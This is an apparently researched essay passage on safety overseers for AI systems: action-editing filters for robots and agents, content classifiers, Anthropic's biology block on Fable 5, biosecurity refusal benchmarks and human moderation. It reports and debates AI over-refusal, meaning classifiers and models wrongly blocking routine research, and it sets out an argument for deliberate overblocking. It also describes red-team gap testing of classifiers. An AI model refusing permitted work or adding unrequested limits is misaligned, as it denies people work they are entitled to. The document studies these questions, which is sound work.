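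The hinge loss also makes λ easy to interpret, as the most task value the editor will give up to prevent one expected violation. Suppose the proposal carries 0.05 expected violations and the edit to the right carries 0.01. The edit prevents 0.04 expected violations and gives up 0.5 units of task value, so it is worth making if λ is above 0.5/0.04 = 12.5. With squared distance, the editor would make the same edit whenever λ is above 4. But λ then converts violations into squared steering, and the same turn of the wheel may lose no task value on an open road and a great deal on a narrow bridge.

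A replacement that sacrifices little of the task also lowers *V*, the loss from a needless intervention, which lowers the blocking threshold. With *H* = 1,000, an edit that cuts *V* from 10 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from about 1% to about 0.05%. The overseer will then change more harmless actions than it would have blocked, but the loss from each mistake is a twentieth as large.

SEditor's editor estimates the task's value with the same critic that trains the proposer. This saves a great deal of learning, but an error in the critic can cause errors in both networks.

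### When the task's value matters

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 14 simulated tasks, with nine random seeds for each. Twelve came from Safety Gym, in which one of two robots has to reach a place, press the right button or push a box through clutter. The other two were car races, one in which the car had to stay on the track and one in which it had to avoid obstacles on the track but could leave it without penalty. The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual Safety Gym allowance.

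The overall score divides task performance by that of a learner with no safety constraint. If violations exceed the target, it also multiplies the result by the target violation rate divided by the actual rate. A system that meets the target and matches the unconstrained learner scores 1. SEditor averaged 1.10, and the best baseline averaged 0.67. That baseline was a single policy network, doubled in size to match SEditor's two, so network size does not explain the difference.

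Scores above 1 come from tasks where the unconstrained learner did badly. In the first race, for example, it had no penalty to keep it on the track and easily got lost. Capping every score at 1 lowers SEditor's average to about 0.95 and leaves the baseline's at 0.67. Part of SEditor's advantage was that it learned faster. With training on the Safety Gym tasks extended to 10 million steps, SEditor averaged 1.04 and the baseline 0.89. SEditor also has to cause violations to learn from them, and its violation rate sometimes drifted around the target, so it is best suited to simulators and other protected settings.

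SEditor also differs from the baselines in other ways, so comparing them does not show whether estimating the task's value helped. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with squared distance and changed nothing else. The results were about the same on the 12 Safety Gym tasks. On the racing tasks the return dropped sharply, and in the race with obstacles the car hardly improved during training.

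They suggest that the size of the edits explains the difference. In a Safety Gym box-pushing task, most edits were close to zero, while in the race with obstacles they clustered at the two extremes. If the proposed action is close to the best one for the task, *Q* is nearly flat around it, and a small edit of size ε loses roughly ½*k*ε², where *k* measures how sharply *Q* bends. If *k* is similar in every direction, ranking small edits by squared distance also ranks them by lost value. For large edits this approximation is no longer accurate, and the shortest edit may lose a lot of value.

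A recorded race shows both kinds of mismatch. When the car had just returned to the track with an obstacle ahead, the proposer steered left and the editor steered right. The critic estimated that this large change lost no task value. An editor trained on distance would have had to weigh the size of that change against safety for no benefit. Later the car was driving along the edge of the track, earning reward for each section it touched. The proposer turned fully left to stay on, and the editor turned slightly less to avoid an obstacle. The two actions were almost the same, but the hinge loss was large because the car might miss the next section.

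The proposer in the distance version also trained with its editor, so in principle it could have learned to suggest actions that needed little editing. Under the separation theorem, this is enough when the filter is perfect and the agent learns the best policy. In the race with obstacles, the editor was imperfect and still changing, and training the proposer with it did not make up for the editor's lack of information about the task's value.

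In another test, the editor output the whole action itself instead of adding a correction to the proposed one. This lowered task performance in Safety Gym but made little difference in the races. When most proposals are already safe, they carry useful information about the task, and an editor that starts from them needs to know little else. If most need large changes, they are a poor guide, and the editor needs its own way of telling good actions from bad ones.

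### Other remedies for costly edits

Four years later, filters still commonly choose a replacement action by its squared distance from the proposed one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the safest available action ignores the task completely, and that switching to it abruptly makes a robot jitter. In a block-stacking task, its filter therefore samples 200 candidate actions, keeps those that pass a safety threshold, and picks the one closest to the proposed action. This preserves some of what the proposed action was meant to do, but the filter doesn't estimate how much the change hurts task performance.

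Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAITH* that such minimal edits are shortsighted, because minimising how far the action moves now leaves out the reward lost later. Their filter still minimises squared distance, with a heavy penalty for predicted harm, but they train the proposer with the filter in place, using the task reward alone. FAITH therefore relies on the proposer to learn what the editor will do, whereas SEditor gives the editor information about the task's value.

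Training the proposer with the filter mattered a good deal in a simulated task where a car drives in a circle near a boundary. FAITH's average return was 19.2, and every test episode was safe. When the proposer trained without the filter's effects, the return fell to 9.0 and 98.4% of episodes were safe. A new proposer that trained with a finished FAITH filter reached 18.5, again with no violations. An editor that knows nothing about the task's value can therefore work well if the agent trains with it, although SEditor's obstacle race shows that such training is not always enough.

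Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas representing people. In a walking task with the filter, it avoided those areas in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. A simpler filter that only adjusted the robot's commanded speed reached the same safety rate with 90% of the return. The walking policy used with the simpler filter had not trained with it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better filter from the effect of training with one.

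In a harder version, each episode began with a push to the robot. FAITH kept the robot out of the protected area in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the safest version of the simpler filter, but its return was 80 rather than 115.5. The robot had learned to fall away from the person when it could not both stay upright and keep clear. Sometimes no action was safe. A perfect filter, as defined earlier, has no action to select in that case, whereas FAITH's penalty favours the action with the least predicted harm. Giving up almost a third of the return for one percentage point of safety is sensible if the area holds a person, but may not be if it holds a cardboard box. The filter cannot distinguish these cases, because the researchers specified the harm in advance and did not count falling as harm.

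An agent can't practise with the filter if its training is already finished. For this case, *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) has the filter search for replacement actions that serve the task. Its four-legged robot has a fixed walking policy that takes target positions for the feet as input. Before each step, the filter simulates the planned footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it simulates hundreds of alternative sets of footholds. It scores each set by the reward used to train the walking policy, minus penalties for hitting obstacles, plus a learned estimate of the return after the simulation ends.

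That learned estimate reduced the distance between the planned and final footholds with all three search methods. It barely affected safety, and in one comparison the robot touched obstacles in 30.3 time steps without the estimate and 31.6 with it. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the walking policy took an extra step. Knowing more about the task's value could not correct these movements, because the filter controlled only the footholds. The experiment measured success by closeness to the original plan, so it does not directly show how much task reward the estimate preserved.

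Searching longer for a good replacement can increase contact with obstacles. When Shirwatkar and colleagues raised the number of search rounds from three to six, search time rose from about a quarter of a second to more than half a second. Contacts with obstacles rose from about 30 time steps to between 46 and 51, because the robot kept walking during the search and the plan was out of date by the time it arrived. The filter also received the exact shape and position of every obstacle, which a robot in a real building would have to work out for itself.

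A simple replacement that ignores the task can also do surprisingly well. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm carrying an object past a charged battery. A conducting object that comes close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. They kept the rejection rule fixed and changed only what the filter did after rejecting a movement. The figures below are for a rule that rejects movements towards both terminals, and most comparisons used 192 episodes.

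| After a rejection | Task completed | Episodes with a hazard | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | none |
| Hold still | 15% | 4% | 21% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 43% | 2% | 2% |
| Calculate a small correction | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| Search for a small correction | 50% | 22% | 4% |

Retreating was the safest option and barely reduced the number of completed tasks, even though it uses no information about where the object has to go. The small corrections gave no statistically significant gain in task success over retreating, and they left the object near the edge of the danger zone, where the next movement could easily take it back in. Holding still did badly, triggering the filter on a fifth of all steps, probably because the scene hardly changed and so the robot's fixed policy kept proposing similar movements.

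These results weaken the case for choosing an edit by how much it disrupts the task, at least when the agent can easily resume its work. An editor that estimates task value well but predicts danger poorly might also keep the agent at the edge of the danger zone, because the quickest route often runs there. Cao and colleagues' filters looked only three control steps ahead. Retreating would also set the task back more in a narrow passage than it did in their open workspace.

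### Knowing which object the robot is reaching for

An editor may need information about what the robot is doing before it can detect danger at all, as with the robot sent to press a button. If a robot is reaching for a bowl next to a wine glass and the filter has no information about which is the target, the safe course is to treat both as obstacles, and the robot can never pick up the bowl.

A separate vision model is usually too slow to identify the target at every movement. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead identify it from inside the robot's own policy, a transformer that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The transformer's attention heads control how much weight each part of the input gets, and the researchers found one head that gave most weight to the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, scores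 each object by adding up this weight over recent frames and dividing by the object's size in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because they are large. If one object scores clearly highest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats the whole scene as obstacles.

After KNOWS identifies the obstacles, it makes the smallest change to the movement that keeps the gripper clear of them. It has some task context, the identity of the target, but does not estimate how much each detour hinders the task.

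Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a simpler filter that received the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table averages their results over four groups of tasks. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completed the task without touching anything it should have avoided.

| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed filter | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 16% | 59% | 57% |
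| Moving | 21% | 26% | 56% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did worse than the fixed filter in six of the eight conditions. The largest loss was in the long tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path, where the safe success rate was 24% with KNOWS and 42.5% with the fixed filter. The fixed filter had an advantage here because the simulator supplied the identity and location of the object to avoid. KNOWS still came close on average, which suggests that the attention head is a fairly good substitute for that information.

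With moving obstacles, KNOWS did better than the fixed filter in all four groups, and by 54 percentage points in one of them. Much of this gain may come from tracking the obstacles rather than from knowing the target, because the fixed filter still covered a place that the obstacle had left. Park and colleagues did not test a filter that tracked a known obstacle without reading the robot's attention, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

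The attention signal was also less useful when the robot was struggling. In 80 long episodes that used the fixed filter, a randomly chosen successful episode had a higher early attention weight on the correct object, relative to the object's size, than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. A filter that gets its task information from the robot may therefore have the worst information when the robot is performing poorly. KNOWS also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still knock the glass over.

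### Correcting instead of refusing

Most safety checks on language models can only refuse. This works if doing nothing is safe and the user can try again, but an agent partway through a task may have left things in a state where stopping is dangerous. Refusal also blocks the useful parts of a request. In the branch cleanup, an overseer could save a copy of every branch and then let the deletion run. The server would still be cleaned up, and any branch deleted by mistake would be easy to restore.

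Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a safety filter to language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained ReGuard, a small language model with one billion parameters, to predict whether an agent's action would lead to failure later and, if so, to supply a different action. ReGuard learned from the outcomes of actions in a simulator rather than from people's labels of safe and unsafe text.

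In the driving test, the agent received a written description of a car's position and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. The car moved past two obstacles at a constant 10 metres a second, covering about 5 metres between decisions. When ReGuard made every decision itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller with access to the car's true position. The general-purpose models tested without further training, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, all scored below 40%.

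ReGuard was much better at avoiding overblocking than at catching danger. It wrongly flagged only about 1% of the actions from which the best possible driver could still have recovered. But it allowed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery attempts failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover. An overseer that corrects actions has to judge its own skill as well as the agent's, since it may have to take over in a situation from which only an expert could recover.

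The researchers then used ReGuard to monitor three other language models, intervening only when it predicted failure. They compared it with a safety classifier that could only stop the car. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, which would not happen with a real car at speed. Agents guarded by the classifier reached the goal no more often than unguarded agents. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models.

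One of the recovery policies that Pandya and colleagues tried could reach the goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way, but pairing it with the classifier barely improved the success rate. The classifier had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash on the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. Correcting an action takes more skill than refusing it, because the overseer has to notice the danger while a good alternative still exists.

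ReGuard's driving results do not show that an overseer can correct well without task knowledge, because its training included the goal as well as the obstacles. It therefore learned to reach the end of the course safely, and Pandya and colleagues credit this for its high success rate when driving alone. A version trained only to avoid crashes might have learned to circle in an empty part of the road.

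In another test, ReGuard could only give verbal advice to another language model acting as the driver. With the advice, the driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%. ReGuard was given the correct steering choice for each piece of advice, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the correct choice itself.

ReGuard's shopping test counted a run as successful if the final total was within budget, which leaves out most of the task's value. The agent started with a cart of up to ten items and a $50 budget, and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, so the test provides no evidence that ReGuard's training beats a more capable general model. Eight carts are also too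 few to detect a modest difference.

The score also didn't depend on what the user wanted to buy. Suppose a $70 cart holds a $30 pack of baby formula and four $10 boxes of chocolates. Removing the formula brings the total under budget in one move, and removing two boxes of chocolates does so in two. Both count as complete successes, and so would removing everything.

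## Content classifiers and specialist questions

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each run content classifiers alongside their language models, which are simpler overseers than ReGuard. A content classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores how likely text is to belong to a forbidden category. It may read the user's request, the main model's answer as it appears, or both, but it cannot write a better answer. If the score crosses a threshold, the surrounding software stops the answer, sends the request to a less capable model, or passes the case to a second classifier.

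The main model can also decline a request, as the 13 models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment did. But a small classifier often decides first, and if it blocks the request, the large model's knowledge of virology doesn't help. Specialists are the most exposed to mistaken blocking. A toxicologist routinely uses many words that also appear in dangerous requests, and someone who doesn't know toxicology can't easily tell the legitimate requests from the dangerous ones.

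### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its model Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A classifier's task skill comes from the training examples and from the language model it is built on, so if the rules treat a whole field as dangerous, the classifier will too.

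*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system, which judged requests and answers separately. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Judging the question and answer separately loses context. "Leave it somewhere warm overnight" is good advice for both bread dough and a bacterial culture, and a classifier that receives only the answer can't distinguish the two. In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement that reads the answer together with the question, in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes, screens all traffic with almost no extra computation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the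 small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. Over a month of traffic, this system refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the first system.

Context accounts for only a small part of that drop. Anthropic's researchers rebuilt the older design and compared it with three successors. They also paid outsiders to look for serious gaps, meaning ways to get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

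| System | Share of production traffic refused | Serious gaps found per 1,000 test queries | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages, both reading the exchange | 0.036% | 0.009 | 28 |
| Final system with the probe | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The rebuilt older design still judged requests and answers separately, but its refusal rate was less than a fifth of the 0.38% first reported. More than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% must therefore have come from something other than judging them together. Better-tuned cutoffs, a different guarded model and a different way of sampling traffic could all have contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

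Reading the whole exchange then cut both refusals and the rate of serious gaps by about half. Since both errors fell, this looks like a rise in *d′* rather than a change of cutoff. The two-stage arrangement left both rates almost unchanged but used far less compute. Adding the probe made gaps rarer still but led to somewhat more refusals. The gap rates are based on very few discoveries, and the last rate reflects a single gap in about 198,000 attempts. The refusal rates are also slightly higher than the true false-positive rates if some of the refused requests were harmful.

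The final system's probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges is refused. If the probe could refuse on its own at the same cutoff, it would stop about a hundred times as many exchanges. Anthropic's researchers also noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An overseer with little competence in a field does much less damage when it can only refer exchanges to a more competent one. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design to approve its coding agent's actions.

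### Low averages and blocked fields

A classifier that refuses only 0.05% of all conversations can still overblock biology heavily, because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. The overall refusal rate is an average of the rates in each field, weighted by the field's share of traffic. Suppose every refusal falls on research biology. If research biology makes up 1% of conversations, the classifier refuses 5% of the conversations in that field. If it makes up only 0.1%, the classifier refuses half of them. A virologist deciding whether to rely on the model therefore needs to know the refusal rate for research biology.

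Long tasks make overblocking worse. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that a refusal at any step can make an agent's whole task fail. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, a 50-step analysis would fail about 40% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows that safeguards can trigger rarely on average and still block almost all queries in one field. The model came with classifiers for several risky subjects, including cybersecurity. When one of them fires, a less capable model answers instead, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as conservatively tuned and says that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That average meant very little for biologists, because Anthropic had intentionally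 launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained.

### Why Anthropic blocked biology, and how it narrowed the block

Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's assessments indicated that it could give a malicious user abilities they would not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can also look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with the skill to misuse such dual-use work also know how to pass it off as ordinary research. Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

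Timing also affected the decision. Anthropic had a broad classifier ready but not a precise one, and waiting for the precise one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. It chose to release the model and accept many false positives in biology. It also set the cutoff with a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, healthcare professionals, and people asking about symptoms or lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design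 still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% is a drop in the number of fallbacks, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate before or after. If the classifier used to fire on 1,000 biology requests, it would now fire on about 150, and every request a toxicologist makes could be among them. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a higher *d′* and how much from a narrower safety margin. The method suggests that *d′* rose, since most of the work went into describing the biology more precisely.

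A fallback also does less damage than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though how much less depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. The company's most capable model scored 85.1%, and the less capable Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. On that test, falling back to Opus 5.5 would matter little if its own safeguards allowed the work.

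The current models follow the same pattern. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit it in risky areas, while Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. On one test of scientific research by agents, the safeguards lowered the score only from 75.3% to 74.6%, but this average too could hide a large loss in a single field. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes biology requests still going to Opus 5.

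### Routine research and concealed threats

Wintermute and colleagues tested AI agents on the kind of professional work these classifiers tend to stop. Fourteen subject experts wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 are invented "red-team" scenarios that look like research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, a step in developing antivenom. Its red-team counterpart asks for help producing a protein without naming it or using the word "toxin", and an agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the attached sequence.

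The researchers ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software through which a model opens files and runs programs) three times on every task. They used two framings. In the direct framing, the agent receives the task as an ordinary request. It may attempt the work, the model may decline, or the provider's filter may block the request. In the meta framing, the agent decides whether the task should be accepted or refused on biosecurity grounds and picks its reasons from a fixed list, but does not do the work.

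In the direct framing, the combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of concealed threats. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than threats, and the gap widened as the tasks' biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. An overseer that blocked 74% of the routine tasks and 62% of the threats would have a *d′* of about −0.3, which is worse than guessing. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that most refusals were a reaction to the wording of the request.

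Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only 4%. The model had more opportunity than the filter to use the data files, but it also had fewer tasks left to decline.

We can infer little about ordinary traffic from these rates. The experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid telltale words, while the routine tasks often contain them, so a filter that relied on vocabulary was bound to do badly. Wintermute and colleagues also don't count every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, because the tasks are legitimate but often dual-use, and a developer may decide to be stricter than the journals that published the original work.

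The meta framing tested whether models do better when they can reason about the risk. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the threats, compared with 13% in the direct framing. Wintermute and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning can find hazards that filters miss, but they call the estimate preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests before the models could decide. In one GPT-5.5 combination, however, the model itself refused 20% of the routine tasks in the meta framing, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model whether a task is dangerous may have lowered its threshold for refusing more than it improved its judgement, much as warier instructions did for Gupta and Tanwisuth's models.

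LatchBio and American Wetware produced the benchmark. LatchBio makes software for biologists and ran the tests on its own platform, and American Wetware uses AI for bioengineering, so both stand to gain if providers loosen their filters. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* objects to "refusal-first" behaviour and quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the paper's authors, who describes his daily experience with frontier models as "one of frustration". The companies have published only the cobra-toxin task and its counterpart, because releasing the rest could be a biosecurity risk. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how harmless the other routine tasks are.

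### Sorting questions by who may have the answer

SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes, built a benchmark around a more detailed policy. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 542 questions and sorted the questions into three sets.

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except vetted people who test the safeguards |
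| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The third set covers ordinary biology, but 10 of its 24 themes are close to the boundary. Questions on these themes concern risky subjects such as virology and bioweapons but ask only for harmless, general or widely known information. Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times, with no sign that the user was a verified researcher. A model that followed the policy would therefore refuse the first two sets and answer the third.

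Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the third set, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model. Its wrongful refusals clustered close to the boundary. Such refusals might affect a virologist every day but would probably never affect a student asking about photosynthesis.

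If the scores were normally distributed, Sonnet 4.6 would have a *d′* of about 2.5. In May, GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the dangerous questions and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones, which implies a *d′* of about 2.5 or higher. So GPT-5.5 separated dangerous from harmless questions at least about as well as Sonnet 4.6, and the large difference in their refusal rates mostly comes from their different cutoffs. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as highly practical ones. An overseer has to know something about laboratory work to judge whether an explanation is close to a usable procedure.

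Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5% in July, when nearly all of the refusals came from Google's filter. The rate at which it answered harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. If wrongful refusals had not changed at all, *d′* would have risen by about 0.7. But wrongful refusals are so rare that a two-point rise, such as from 0.5% to 2.5%, would cancel most of that gain. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous questions fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so any of these scores may soon be out of date.

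Strict models also missed some harm. Marshall and colleagues found one theme in the catastrophe set, which they leave unnamed for safety, where most of the 52 models answered every question. The four strictest models, all from Anthropic, answered up to 83% of the questions in that theme when they should have refused, and the theme accounted for more than two-fifths of the harm they missed. Lowering the cutoff until the classifier caught these questions would also block many harmless biology questions. Someone who recognised why the theme was dangerous could instead write a rule for it.

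SecureBio's BioTIER and LatchBio's benchmark test different requests, which may explain why their results on over-refusal seem to conflict. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode", but BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while LatchBio's routine tasks are hands-on research with real data. SecureBio's policy would probably put some of that research in the middle set, where a model should refuse anyone it cannot verify. Under that policy, some of the refusals LatchBio reports as blocking legitimate work would be correct. The organisations disagree more about what an unverified user should be able to get than about how the models behave.

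Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though SecureBio says its funders had no part in the questions or the analysis. Other developers have begun to use the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that its model scored 64.6% on the questions a model should refuse, the second highest of 13 models. That score has to be read alongside the share of harmless questions the model answered, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

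### More biological knowledge, or more knowledge of the user

One way to reduce overblocking is to give the classifier more task skill, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Fable 5's constitution. The cobra-toxin pair suggests that more skill would reduce both missed harms and overblocking. A classifier that could interpret the attached sequence would stop the production of the toxin, and one that understood antivenom work would allow the harmless request.

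More skill doesn't help an overseer tell harmful users from harmless ones when both send the same request. Suppose 10,000 people ask, in identical words, how to grow a certain virus, and 9,999 of them are working on vaccines while one intends harm. Even the best virologist, who could explain what the procedure does and how dangerous it could be, would have to put the chance of bad intent at one in 10,000 for every sender. On these requests, *d′* is zero for any overseer that has only the text. To distinguish the senders, the overseer needs task context, meaning who is asking and why.

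Verification can supply some evidence about a user's intent. Suppose that letting one harmful request through is 100,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so the overseer should block a request when the chance of bad intent is above about one in 100,000. If even one of 10,000 people sending the same request intends harm, the overseer should refuse them all. If checks on users' identities and institutions reduce that chance to one in a million, it should answer those who pass, even though the request is the same.

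Anthropic now does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only when Fable 5.1 was the newest model, and Anthropic now invites researchers to apply. By default, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This partly makes up for weaker blocking because Anthropic can cut off a customer whose requests turn out to be suspicious, although the customer will still have any answers the model has already given.

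Marshall and colleagues recommend verified access for their middle set, but they note that users may share credentials, impostors may get through, and institutions differ in how well they supervise staff. It is also easier to verify who someone is than what they intend. A genuine virologist can have bad intentions, and a well-meaning student or independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. A verified access programme therefore still needs a skilled classifier for its verified users. Marshall and colleagues would keep the catastrophe set closed even to verified users, except those testing the safeguards.

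### The case for deliberate overblocking

When misuse could kill very large numbers of people, there is a good argument for blocking far more requests than are harmful. If blocking most of biology for two months removes a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, the block saves ten lives on average. The loss is whatever the strongest model could have added to biology and medicine in those two months beyond the weaker model and other tools, and that may well be smaller. The disaster would also be irreversible, whereas the company can lift the block whenever it has a better classifier. And if the alternative is to hold back the whole model, a broad block stops less harmless work.

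The argument could fail by the same arithmetic, because medical research also saves lives. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to help the world is in biology and medicine. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes its models' work on protein design and analytical chemistry, both part of early drug development, and acknowledges that its most capable model was blocking life-science research at the time. If that model could bring a widely needed drug forward by even a few weeks, the ten lives in the example would no longer decide the question.

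The estimate of the danger is also hard to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk from that later model relies largely on subjective evidence, and that the company has disclosed no independent assessment. The danger could still be large, but the company deciding how much to block is also the main source of the estimate that justifies the blocking, and outsiders have little evidence for judging whether that estimate is too high or too low.

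Blocking one model prevents less harm if another will answer. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. They checked whether an answer contained the requested substance, not whether it was correct, so a permissive model may still be much less useful to an attacker than the strongest one. But SecureBio estimates that closed models lead freely downloadable ones by only about four months. If that is right, a very broad block is easiest to defend just after a launch, when the model can do things that no other can, and becomes harder to defend each month. Anthropic narrowed its block after two months, although it attributed the change to a better classifier.

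A broad block can also miss dangerous requests that fall outside it. In LatchBio's direct framing, even the strictest combination let through at least 38% of the concealed threats, while the highest refusal rate for routine tasks was 74%. Those tests came before Fable 5's much broader block, which might have caught more. But even a classifier that blocks everything it recognises as biology can miss a dangerous sequence in a file with an ordinary name if it can't identify the sequence.

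## Human moderators and knowledge of language and context

For a moderator, task competence means understanding what a post means in the community where it appears. Unlike a gene sequence, which codes for the same toxin whoever reads it, a social media post can be a threat in one town and a joke in the next, and the moderator who decides whether to remove it may live on another continent. Moderators need skill in the language, including its dialects, slang and insults, and enough context to know who is speaking to whom, and about what. They also need to know the post's value to readers, which can be great if it is a journalist's report from a war.

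### How a post reaches a moderator

On Meta's Facebook and Instagram, classifiers flag some posts and users report others. Software removes some of these posts automatically and puts others in a queue for moderators. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), a post's place in the queue depends on how severe the suspected violation is, how widely the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. A moderator then compares the post with the written rules and records which rule, if any, it breaks. Meta also uses these decisions to train its classifiers.

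Moderators often work for contractors and have to meet quotas. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a team whose members each review 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. They think real platforms probably spend less effort than that.

If the moderator removes the post, the author may also get a strike, which can make the whole account harder to find or restrict what it can do. The author can appeal, and Meta cancels the strike if it reverses the decision.

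### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into two weeks of violence in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Many Palestinians complained that Meta was silencing them. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds through a trust to review its moderation, called for an independent inquiry. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, studied individual cases and examined Meta's internal data. It published its findings in September 2022.

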